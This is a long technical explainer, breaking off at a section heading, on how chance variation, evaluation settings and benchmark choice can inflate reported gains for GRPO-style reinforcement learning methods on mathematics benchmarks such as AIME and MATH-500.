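# Benchmark overfitting in reinforcement learning for language models

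## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and how its results are scored

Benchmark overfitting occurs when a method improves scores on a particular test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. It is an old problem in machine learning, and it matters in reinforcement learning for language models because a large body of research there relies on one kind of evidence. Researchers make a small change to the algorithm for training a model to reason, then show a gain of a few percentage points on competition mathematics. Such a gain may come from a better algorithm, but it may also have several other causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works and how people compute the scores.

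### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that the model's parameters determine. It will therefore usually write two different answers to the same question if asked twice. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling answers, scoring them, and changing the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

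In earlier work, the score usually came from a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, and returns 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

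The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). (The original run still used a learned reward model, and sampled 64 answers per question.) With a right-or-wrong checker, one step goes like this:

1. Take a problem from the training set and sample a group of answers to it from the current model. Eight or sixteen is typical.
2. Run the checker on each answer. The result is a list of ones and zeros.
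3. Turn each reward into an "advantage", a number for how much better or worse that answer did than the rest of its group.
4. Change the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

In practice, each step covers a batch of problems. Huang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *MGE-PO*, used 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. Over 624 steps, this came to roughly 640,000 answers in one run.

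The advantage of answer *i*, with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ answers is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model gets 2 answers right out of 8. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two large positive numbers exactly balance the six small negative ones. Had the model got 6 right out of 8, the sizes would swap, and the two rare failures would get the strong push. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a silly step on the way to a correct result earns as much credit as the clever one.

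If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated from published success rates on about 215,000 problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight.

Step 4 also includes clipping, which discourages large changes to the model. Trainers often make several parameter updates from one batch of answers, so after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. GRPO therefore computes, for each token, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1.2 for a token in a good answer, or falls below 0.8 for a token in a bad one, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

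### How small the changes are

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, call GRPO a de facto standard, and most new proposals are edits to it. Three of them turn up constantly, both as methods in their own right and as the rivals that newer methods have to beat:

- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes two divisions, the one by the group's standard deviation and another by the length of the answer.
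- DAPO, from a team at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong in *DAPO* (2025), raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, replaces groups that are all right or all wrong with fresh ones, averages over tokens instead of over answers, and penalizes answers that run too long.
- GSPO, from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, computes the probability ratio and clips it once for the whole answer instead of token by token.

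In the worked example, Dr. GRPO would change the advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO's higher clipping limit lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise to 0.0128 before clipping takes effect, compared with 0.012 under GRPO. Some of these changes are closely related algebraically. They all leave the checker and the base model (the model the run starts from) the same.

Newer proposals are similar in scale. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) clips by segments of an answer, which puts it between GRPO and GSPO. MGE-PO adds a bonus to right answers and a penalty to wrong ones, and the size of each depends on how uncertain the model was while writing. In one configuration, the bonus is at most 0.5 and the penalty at most 0.3.

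A small change to an algorithm can still have a large effect on training. Zheng and colleagues report that GRPO's token-by-token ratios can make the training of very large models collapse beyond repair, and that GSPO trains a 30-billion-parameter model stably without the workaround GRPO needed. A new algorithm therefore has to be judged by its results rather than by the size of the change.

### The tests

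Those results nearly always come from the same few mathematics benchmarks. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) both list the benchmarks' sizes, and their counts agree to within one problem. The last column below, calculated from those sizes, shows how much the score changes if a model gets one more problem right.

| Benchmark | Problems | What they are | One problem is worth |
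|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | 0.08 points |
| OlympiadBench | 674 or 675 | Olympiad mathematics, English, text only | 0.15 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty | 0.2 points |
| Minerva | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 0.37 points |
| AMC'23 | 40 | American Mathematics Competitions, 2023 | 2.5 points |
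| AIME'24, AIME'25, AIME'26 | 30 each | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, by year | 3.3 points |

Some of these benchmarks are subsets of larger datasets. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. *When2Think* (2026) explains that the OlympiadBench figure includes only the English mathematics problems without pictures, from a full set of 8,476 problems. AIME is held twice a year, and the 30 problems come from both sittings.

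The same benchmark name can refer to different problem sets. "AMC" usually means the 40-problem set, but in *Figure It Out* (2025) it means a set of 83. Scores from both sets may appear in the same column of results. Liu and colleagues scored one answer per problem, so each of their percentages must correspond to a whole number of correct answers. Their AMC column contains 43.4%, which is 36 of 83 problems but isn't possible with 40, and 22.5%, which is 9 of 40 problems but isn't possible with 83.

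Papers then tend to average the benchmarks, giving each the same weight. In the six-benchmark average that Huang and colleagues use, half of the weight goes to AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, which have 100 problems between them, and half to MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which have more than 1,400. One AIME problem moves that average as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems, so most of a reported average gain can come from very few problems.

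### Counting right answers

Since a model answers differently each time, "how many did it get right?" needs a definition. There are three in common use.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over the problems. The crude way to estimate it is to sample one answer per problem and calculate the fraction that are right.

Avg@k estimates the same quantity as pass@1 with less noise. It is the fraction of *k* sampled answers to each problem that are right, averaged over problems. Some papers call it mean@k or Acc@k, and others still call it pass@1. *Growing and Transferring Pathways*, for instance, uses "pass@1" for a mean over eight answers. Papers often sample 32 answers per problem on AIME and AMC and one on larger test sets. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) does this, citing the small size of those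 two tests.

Pass@k is a different quantity: the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, give the standard estimator. Sample *n* answers to a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and call the number of right ones *c*. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* answers that contain no right one. Take the 8 answers from before, 2 of them right, and let *k* be 4. There are 70 ways to pick four answers out of eight, and 15 of them miss both right answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, which gives 0.68. Over many repetitions the shortcut comes out too low on average, while the formula above averages out to the true value. That is what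 "unbiased" means here.

Avg@k and pass@k can rank methods differently. In Huang and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO scores higher than DAPO on Minerva by avg@32 (46.7% against 44.5%) but much lower by pass@32 (60.3% against 74.6%). The GRPO model gave more right answers overall, but on fewer problems. On AIME'24, the same model's avg@32 of 5.5% is 53 right answers out of 960, and its pass@32 of 13.3% means that all 53 were on just four problems.

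### The usual experiment

Lai-Dang and Shin's study is typical. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, once each with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and HISPO. They then tested the resulting models on six benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. On AIME'25, HISPO scored 2.5 points higher than GSPO, the best of the others. That benchmark has 30 problems, so each score is based on 240 answers. The HISPO model had 20 correct answers and the GSPO model had 14, a difference of six.

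Other papers follow the same design with different models and training problems. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base and about 10,000 problems, and found that their rule added between 3.2 and 3.7 points to a six-benchmark average, depending on which existing algorithm they added it to. Carrino and colleagues used 1,800 GSM8K problems to train three smaller models, two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model (from Meta) with 1 billion. Their method, a simplified GRPO without clipping, scores higher than GRPO on the average of five English benchmarks by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 points respectively. On AMC'23, it solves one more problem than GRPO with the smallest model, one fewer with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the same number with Llama.

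The gain over the base model is often far bigger than one RLVR algorithm's lead over another. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 71.0%. There is little doubt that RLVR raises scores, though how much of the rise is new ability is a separate question. Comparisons between RLVR algorithms are harder to judge because the differences are typically one to three points.

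*DAPO* reports a score of 50% on AIME'24, 20 points above plain GRPO, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32 answers per problem. The team added its changes one at a time. The score rose by 8 points with the last change, which replaced groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, and by 1 point with averaging over tokens. The 1-point gain warrants much more suspicion than the 20-point lead, though both appear in the same table.

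This setting is widely used partly because its answers are easy to check, whereas essays and business plans have no comparable check. AIME answers are integers, so the checker does little more than compare two numbers. For this reason, the DAPO team rewrote its own training problems to have integer answers. Where an answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, they had a language model change the question to ask for *a* + *b* + *c*.

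Compute is another reason. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, which a university group can afford. Lai-Dang and Shin say they chose a 1.7-billion-parameter model to fit their budget, and they list larger models and longer runs as future work.

Nearly all work on this kind of training now starts from Qwen models. Anyone can download them, they come in convenient sizes, and they respond well to the training. A model that never produces a right answer earns no reward and has nothing to learn from, so it is much easier to start with a base model that sometimes succeeds. When Liu and colleagues compared six base models by pass@8 on MATH questions, the Qwen2.5 models did best, ahead even of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists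 21 openly available reasoning models, all of them descended from Qwen2.5 models. The ten trained with reinforcement learning have either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and their AIME'24 scores are based on anywhere from 1 to 64 answers per problem.

Each of these choices is defensible on its own, but together they mean that much of what researchers believe about RLVR algorithms comes from testing small models from one family on a few hundred competition problems, often with score differences of only a handful of answers.

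A new algorithm that is no better than GRPO can still score two points higher for several reasons. The gap may be due to luck, either in the answers the researchers sampled or in the training run itself. They may have chosen the checkpoint (a saved stage of the training run), the settings or the benchmarks with the test scores in mind. They may have trained or evaluated GRPO poorly. The base model may already know this kind of task, or the test problems themselves, so that almost any training raises the score. The benchmark may no longer separate good methods from bad ones. Or the training may have been so narrow that the gain holds only for these problems. Several of these can affect the same table of results, and a method that benefits from them may still be a real improvement.

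## Chance variation in scores and between training runs

Chance can affect a reported gain in three ways. Models sample their answers at random, so scoring the same model twice gives two different scores. A test contains only some of the problems it might have contained, and a different selection would have favored different models. Training is also random, so running the same recipe twice produces two different models. Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the first kind of variation, so even a very repeatable score can be weak evidence that one algorithm beats another.

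### Sampled answers and chosen problems

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 30% on problems of AIME difficulty, and someone scores it on 30 such problems with one answer each. The standard deviation of that score, roughly its typical distance from the long-run average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 points. About a third of such scores land further than that from 30%, so 20% and 40% are both unremarkable results for this model.

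The 8.4 points mix luck in the answers with luck in the problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity. Write $p_i$ for the model's chance of solving problem *i*, $\bar p$ for the average of those chances, and $N$ for the number of problems. Then

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N} = \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{N}$$

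The left side is the total variance, the square of the standard deviation. The first term on the right is the variance from resampling answers to the same problems, and the second is the variance from drawing different problems.

How much of the 8.4-point standard deviation comes from the choice of problems and how much from sampling depends on the model. If a model always solved the same nine of the 30 problems and never solved the rest, it would score exactly 30% every time, and all of the variation would come from the choice of problems. All of it would come from sampling if the model had a 30% chance of solving each problem. Real models fall in between. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model that averages 28.7% on AIME'24, ten times and found a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A hypothetical model that always solves three of the problems,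 never solves 18, and solves each of the other nine two-thirds of the time would have almost the same average and standard deviation.

Variances add up, whereas standard deviations don't. The total variance is 8.4² ≈ 70, and resampling accounts for 4.8² ≈ 23 of it. That leaves 47 for the choice of problems, a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. Averaging *k* answers per problem divides the resampling variance by *k* and leaves the rest alone:

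| Answers per problem | From sampled answers | From chosen problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Averaging over 32 samples per problem (avg@32) makes a model's AIME'24 score nearly repeatable, but it hardly improves the estimate of how well the model does on similar problems.

Whether the 6.9 points matter depends on whether the score is meant to measure ability on other problems. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published question bank, where only those questions count, so the choice of problems is irrelevant. The choice does matter for AIME'24, because the answers to its 30 problems are public and nobody needs a model to solve them. The figure is approximate, since it is calculated as if the problems were random draws from a large pool, whereas the AIME's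 writers deliberately mix easy and hard ones, but it is still a useful guide. The difference between scores on two independent sets of 30 would have a standard deviation of about 9.8 points from the choice of problems alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scores 22.3% on AIME'25, about six points lower than on AIME'24, and a drop of that size needs no special explanation.

### Comparing two methods on the same problems

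If the same 9.8 points applied to the gap between a new algorithm and GRPO, there would be no point in looking for two-point gains on AIME. It doesn't, because both models answer the same problems. When a test happens to contain many problems that suit this kind of model, both scores go up, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. In symbols,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

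and the covariance is large when the two models find the same problems hard. Two models trained from one base on one dataset usually do. If their chances of success correlate at 0.9 across problems, the 9.8 points shrink to 9.8 × √0.1 ≈ 3.1.

Statisticians call this pairing. It reduces the chance variation that comes from the choice of problems, while averaging reduces the variation that comes from the models' answers. Using both helps much more than using either alone, as Wang calculates for models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant (meaning that chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good). Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and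 4.

Wang also derives a rule of thumb from comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. In the common case of one answer per problem, the standard deviation of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For AIME at 30% accuracy, that is 8.4 points, so one model would need to lead by about 16. For MATH-500 at 80%, it is 1.8 points, and a lead of 3.5 would be enough.

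Every point on a plot of test score against training step usually comes from the same problems, so one method's curve can stay above another's for the whole run only because of which problems were chosen. Wang gives a deliberately extreme example, in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Repeating the test would always show the same two-question lead, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

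It is therefore worth measuring how much of the chance variation comes from the models' answers rather than from the choice of problems. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. A paired comparison with one attempt per task found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, just short of significance. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard deviations. The choice of problems contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard deviation as the answers did, presumably because the two models were so similar.

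A paired bootstrap does this calculation without a formula. It draws 30 problems at random from the test's 30, with repeats allowed, recomputes the difference between the two methods on that draw, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) used it to compare their training method, CANON, with TTRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer. They trained both on unlabeled AMC problems and scored 32 answers per problem on AIME'24. CANON led by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.7. When they trained both on a larger pool of problems, it led by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 9.2. The leads are similar, but only the first interval excludes zero, because the gap between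 the two models varied less from problem to problem after AMC training.

These intervals are much narrower than an unpaired calculation would give, but they are still several points wide. They also describe only two particular finished models. If either training run had gone differently, the interval would have had a different center, and the bootstrap can't measure how different.

### What repeated scoring shows

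Hochlehnert and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of evaluation noise. They scored each of nine reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH-500 with 20 evaluation seeds, keeping everything else fixed.

They describe the resulting standard deviations as "ranging from 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds", but a standard deviation on AIME'24 can't be as high as 15 points. With 30 problems, independent sampling can produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points, and only if the model has an even chance of solving every problem. In their table of results, which uses ten seeds per model, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 9 points, with a maximum of 8.9. The 15 points are probably the gap between a model's best and worst seed. With 20 seeds, that gap averages about 3.7 standard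 deviations, so a gap of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4, in line with the table.

Even the smaller standard deviations are substantial. At 4.8 points, a model's score can rise or fall by one or two problems from one evaluation to the next, and two evaluations of the same model will differ by more than 6 points over a third of the time.

In the table, the ± in "28.7 ± 4.8" is the standard deviation of single scorings. The average of ten scorings has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Reading the ± as the error on the average would make real differences look like noise, which matters for the same paper's re-evaluation of published models.

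Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Ten is a sensible minimum, but not a special number, since the noise falls steadily with the square root of the number of answers. Reducing the noise from 1.5 points with ten seeds to 0.75 points takes 40 seeds.

Later measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports four single-answer evaluation rounds for each of three models. The standard deviations between rounds were 6 to 8 points on AIME'24, 3 to 5 on AIME'25, and under 0.6 on MATH. The highest-scoring model's average on AIME'24 was 3.3 points above the next one's. With four rounds each, the standard deviation of that gap is about 5 points, so the rounds can't establish which of the two is better on AIME'24.

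With 32 answers per problem, the noise is much smaller. Gkountouras and colleagues scored three fixed checkpoints on AIME'24 under three sampling seeds and found standard deviations of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 points. The calculation above gives 0.85 for a model like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. On their 83-problem AMC set, the standard deviations for two checkpoints were 0.2 and 0.8. They conclude that differences of a point or less on 30 problems are within evaluation noise, even when each score averages 960 answers.

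Many published comparisons fall between these cases. In Lai-Dang and Shin's comparison, HISPO scored 2.5 points higher than GSPO on AIME'25, with eight answers per problem. Sampling alone gives that difference a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, though less if the right answers were concentrated on a few problems, as they often are. The lead could be real, but these answers are not enough to establish it.

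### Settings, machines and length limits

Some variation in scores is systematic. Its cause affects every scoring in the same way, so averaging over more seeds won't remove it. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several such causes.

Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how the model draws its next token. Temperature sets how strongly the model favors likely tokens, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest one. Top-p discards the unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution. Across temperatures from 0 to 1, a model's average score varied by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures generally gave better but less consistent scores. Changing top-p moved scores by up to 8 points. The temperature range covers settings used in practice, since the 21 published models surveyed had been tested on AIME'24 at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. If a paper copies its baseline's score from elsewhere,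 a difference in temperature can therefore change the comparison by more than the gain the paper reports.

The evidence that hardware affects scores is weaker than it first appears. The team ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Hardware could plausibly affect scores, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently and one changed token can change the rest of an answer. But this is like changing the evaluation seed, so averaging over seeds should shrink the effect. With ten seeds per cluster and standard deviations like those in the team's table, the best and worst of five clusters would differ by 3 to 6 points through sampling alone. A 6-point gap is therefore unsurprising, but an 8-point gap is above that range, so there may be a real difference between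 the machines or their software.

They also compared two evaluation frameworks, the programs that pose the problems and extract the answers. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% under both lighteval and evalchemy, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% under lighteval and 17.7% under evalchemy. They summarize the effect as one or two points, but the differences here are zero and 4.5 points. Each score is an average over only three seeds, so the 4.5-point gap has a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 points, and this experiment doesn't settle how much the framework matters.

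The limit on answer length has a much clearer effect. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gives an answer, and if it reaches the limit first, it scores zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced the scores of all three models they tried, by different amounts. The published evaluations in their survey used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

Learning to finish within the token limit can look exactly like better reasoning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released reinforcement-learning models with their base models on physics and mathematics problems, and split each change in score into parts, including how often the model finished in time and how often it was right once it had finished. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where training had helped the model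 finish at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and their base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Training had made the answers shorter, so more of them fit within a tight limit. Conversely, several models trained to write long answers scored below their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the longer limits used in their training.

Changing the length limit doesn't always change how methods rank. When Gkountouras and colleagues lowered the limit from 4,608 to 3,072 tokens, four models lost between 5 and 9 points on AMC, but their ranking stayed the same. Absolute scores are therefore much less comparable between papers than within one, and even within one paper the limit should be high enough for every model to finish its answers.

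### From one training run to the next

Scoring a model more carefully cannot show whether it came from a lucky training run. The training seed fixes the order of the problems and the answers the model samples while it learns, and early differences tend to grow. If the model happens to find a good approach at step 5, the update makes that approach more likely, which changes what the model samples and learns from at step 6.

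Researchers who trained agents to play games and control simulated robots encountered this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, with identical settings, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues trained published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, for which papers usually reported only a handful of runs, and showed that the small samples had led to unreliable rankings. They urged researchers to report intervals instead of single averages. Training a language model costs far more than training an Atari agent, and single runs, like Lai-Dang and Shin's,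 are common again.

How many runs would be enough? Suppose researchers train each of two methods *n* times, and the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation σ. Each method's average then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between the two averages has one of σ√(2/n). To call a gain significant at the usual 5% level, the researchers need to observe a difference of at least $z_\alpha = 1.96$ of these units. But if the true gain Δ were exactly that large, they would observe less than that half the time and miss it. To catch it 80% of the time, Δ has to exceed the threshold by a further $z_\beta = 0.84$ units. So

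$$\Delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad n = \frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of σ/Δ, so halving Δ, the gain one hopes to detect, quadruples the number of runs. The table gives the number of runs for each method, so an experiment comparing two methods needs twice as many.

| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
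|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 | 393 |

The bottom row is the case that Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, makes the center of a chapter on evaluation. The book draws on experiments with one or a few GPUs, and 5 points is its measured spread between runs. From this Verma argues that most small gains in the literature, including many of the book's own, are indefensible. (One caption in the chapter calls a 5-point gain defensible after three runs, which contradicts the formula. Three runs per method would detect such a gain only about a quarter of the time.)

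The smallest run counts in the table are too low because the formula assumes that σ is already known. When researchers must estimate σ from the same few runs, they need five or six runs where the table lists four. One or two runs are too few to give a usable estimate.

The formula can also be used to calculate how often a change with no real benefit will appear to work. With one run per method and a σ of 5 points, a new algorithm that is exactly as good as GRPO will beat it by 2 points or more 39% of the time. With a σ of 1 point, this happens 8% of the time. The rate of false improvements therefore depends heavily on σ, and published measurements of σ differ by more than a factor of ten.

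### How large is the spread between runs?

Some of the lowest figures for variation between seeds come from large training runs on programming problems. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using Dr. GRPO with DAPO-style clipping, with three seeds for each of three reward rules. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation of pass@1 was about 0.5 points or less for the larger model and between 0.7 and 1.0 points for the smaller one.

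Other reinforcement learning experiments give similar figures. *PRIOR* (2026) reports GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from two starting checkpoints, with three seeds each. Across five pooled benchmarks, the standard deviation was 0.19 points from one checkpoint and 1.08 from the other. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves to long training runs to predict the level at which performance will plateau. Based on three independent runs, the margin of error on that level is 0.02, or 2 points.

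The higher figures for variation between seeds come from more varied settings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They used supervised training on written solutions, not reinforcement learning, so the result shows only that a spread this large can occur in training language models. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports an even larger spread under reinforcement learning. Its method trains an image that serves as part of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On one task, three seeds with a 0.8-billion-parameter model gave scores from 68.4% to 83.2%, a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

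Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, since nearly all of these figures rest on three runs. A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. A measured spread of half a point is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a true spread of 2 points. Even the contrast in *PRIOR* between 0.19 and 1.08 isn't firm evidence that one starting checkpoint trains more consistently than the other, because with three runs each, chance would produce a ratio that extreme about 6% of the time if both were equally consistent.

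Part of the spread in scores between training runs is evaluation noise, which is larger on short tests. When Gkountouras and colleagues repeated their self-distillation training (which is not reinforcement learning), the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points on 83 AMC problems and 1.7 points on the 30 AIME'24 problems. Resampling AIME answers from a fixed checkpoint gave a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points. Subtracting the variances leaves between 1.2 and 1.5 points for the training itself. On AMC, evaluation noise is enough to explain the whole spread.

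*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for models that carry out software tasks. Scores from three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs varied only slightly more than repeated scores from one of them. The runs also differed in training length or learning rate, so seeds alone might have produced even less variation. *LODESTAR* (2026) better separates the effect of changing the seed from that of rerunning the same code. A system trained by reinforcement learning to improve question answering scored 53.43 and 53.33 in two runs with the same seed, on a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answers. Across three seeds, which changed the order and grouping of the training questions, the standard deviation was 0.54, about five times the difference between the two same-seed runs.

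Pooling many problems also hides variation in individual benchmarks and kinds of error. In *PRIOR*, the checkpoint with a standard deviation of 1.08 on the pooled score had a standard deviation of 3.36 on CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues found that the share of hard problems their 32-billion-parameter model got wrong through faulty logic, as opposed to slow code, had a standard deviation of 3.3 points under one reward rule, even though the overall score barely varied. A claim about one benchmark or one kind of error therefore needs more runs than a claim about an overall average, and AIME'24 on its own is about the worst case.

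The largest spreads seem to come from occasional failures. Of the three Greek models, the one that scored 68.7% left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It also scored about 20 points below them on logic questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced a seed-to-seed swing on those questions in one of their models to a tendency to answer "unknown" when the right answer was "true". They attribute the drop more to answering habits than to lost ability, and suggest that about one run in three may go wrong in this way. If so, the scores don't follow a bell curve, and the power formula is only a rough guide. Reporting how often runs fail and how good the successful runs are would be more informative.

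The variation between runs also depends on what training is allowed to change. On the task where scores with trained images varied by almost 15 points in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, training adapters (small sets of added weights) for the same model gave scores within 1.6 points of each other across three seeds. The low-spread programming runs used a very small learning rate and thousands of steps. None of these studies varied such factors one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.

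These measurements help least in the setting that matters most here, which is GRPO and its variants on small Qwen models tested on AIME. A standard deviation of 1 to 2 points on an average of several benchmarks would fit most of the reinforcement learning results, and detecting a 2-point gain would then take between 4 and 16 runs per method. That is practical for a small model that trains in a day on eight GPUs, but not at the scale of Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, where one run of a 32-billion-parameter model took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs. Sixteen such runs for each of two methods would take about 360,000 GPU-hours.

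Researchers who can't do more runs can try to reduce σ. They can score more problems and more answers, which reduces evaluation noise, or look for a more stable training recipe. In Verma's experiments, a version of the model with weights stored in 4 bits varied about a third as much between runs as the 16-bit version, which cut the runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. However, a gain measured with the 4-bit model may not hold for the 16-bit one.

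Measuring the variation between checkpoints within a single run costs almost nothing and is a good way to identify noisy benchmarks before spending money on them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that in pretraining, the benchmarks whose scores varied most over a run's last few checkpoints also varied most when the initial weights or the data order changed (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). But this measurement can't replace extra seeds for estimating the σ in the formula, as Verma points out, because all the checkpoints share the chance effects of their run. The formula also assumes that researchers compare all of their runs, so it doesn't hold when they pick the best of several noisy scores.

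## Choosing checkpoints, settings and benchmarks by their test scores

When researchers score several models and report the best result, that score is too high on average, even if they measured every score correctly. The top model may be good, lucky or both, and you can't tell which from the score alone. If someone scores it again, the result tends to be lower because the luck doesn't carry over.

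### How a maximum creates a gain

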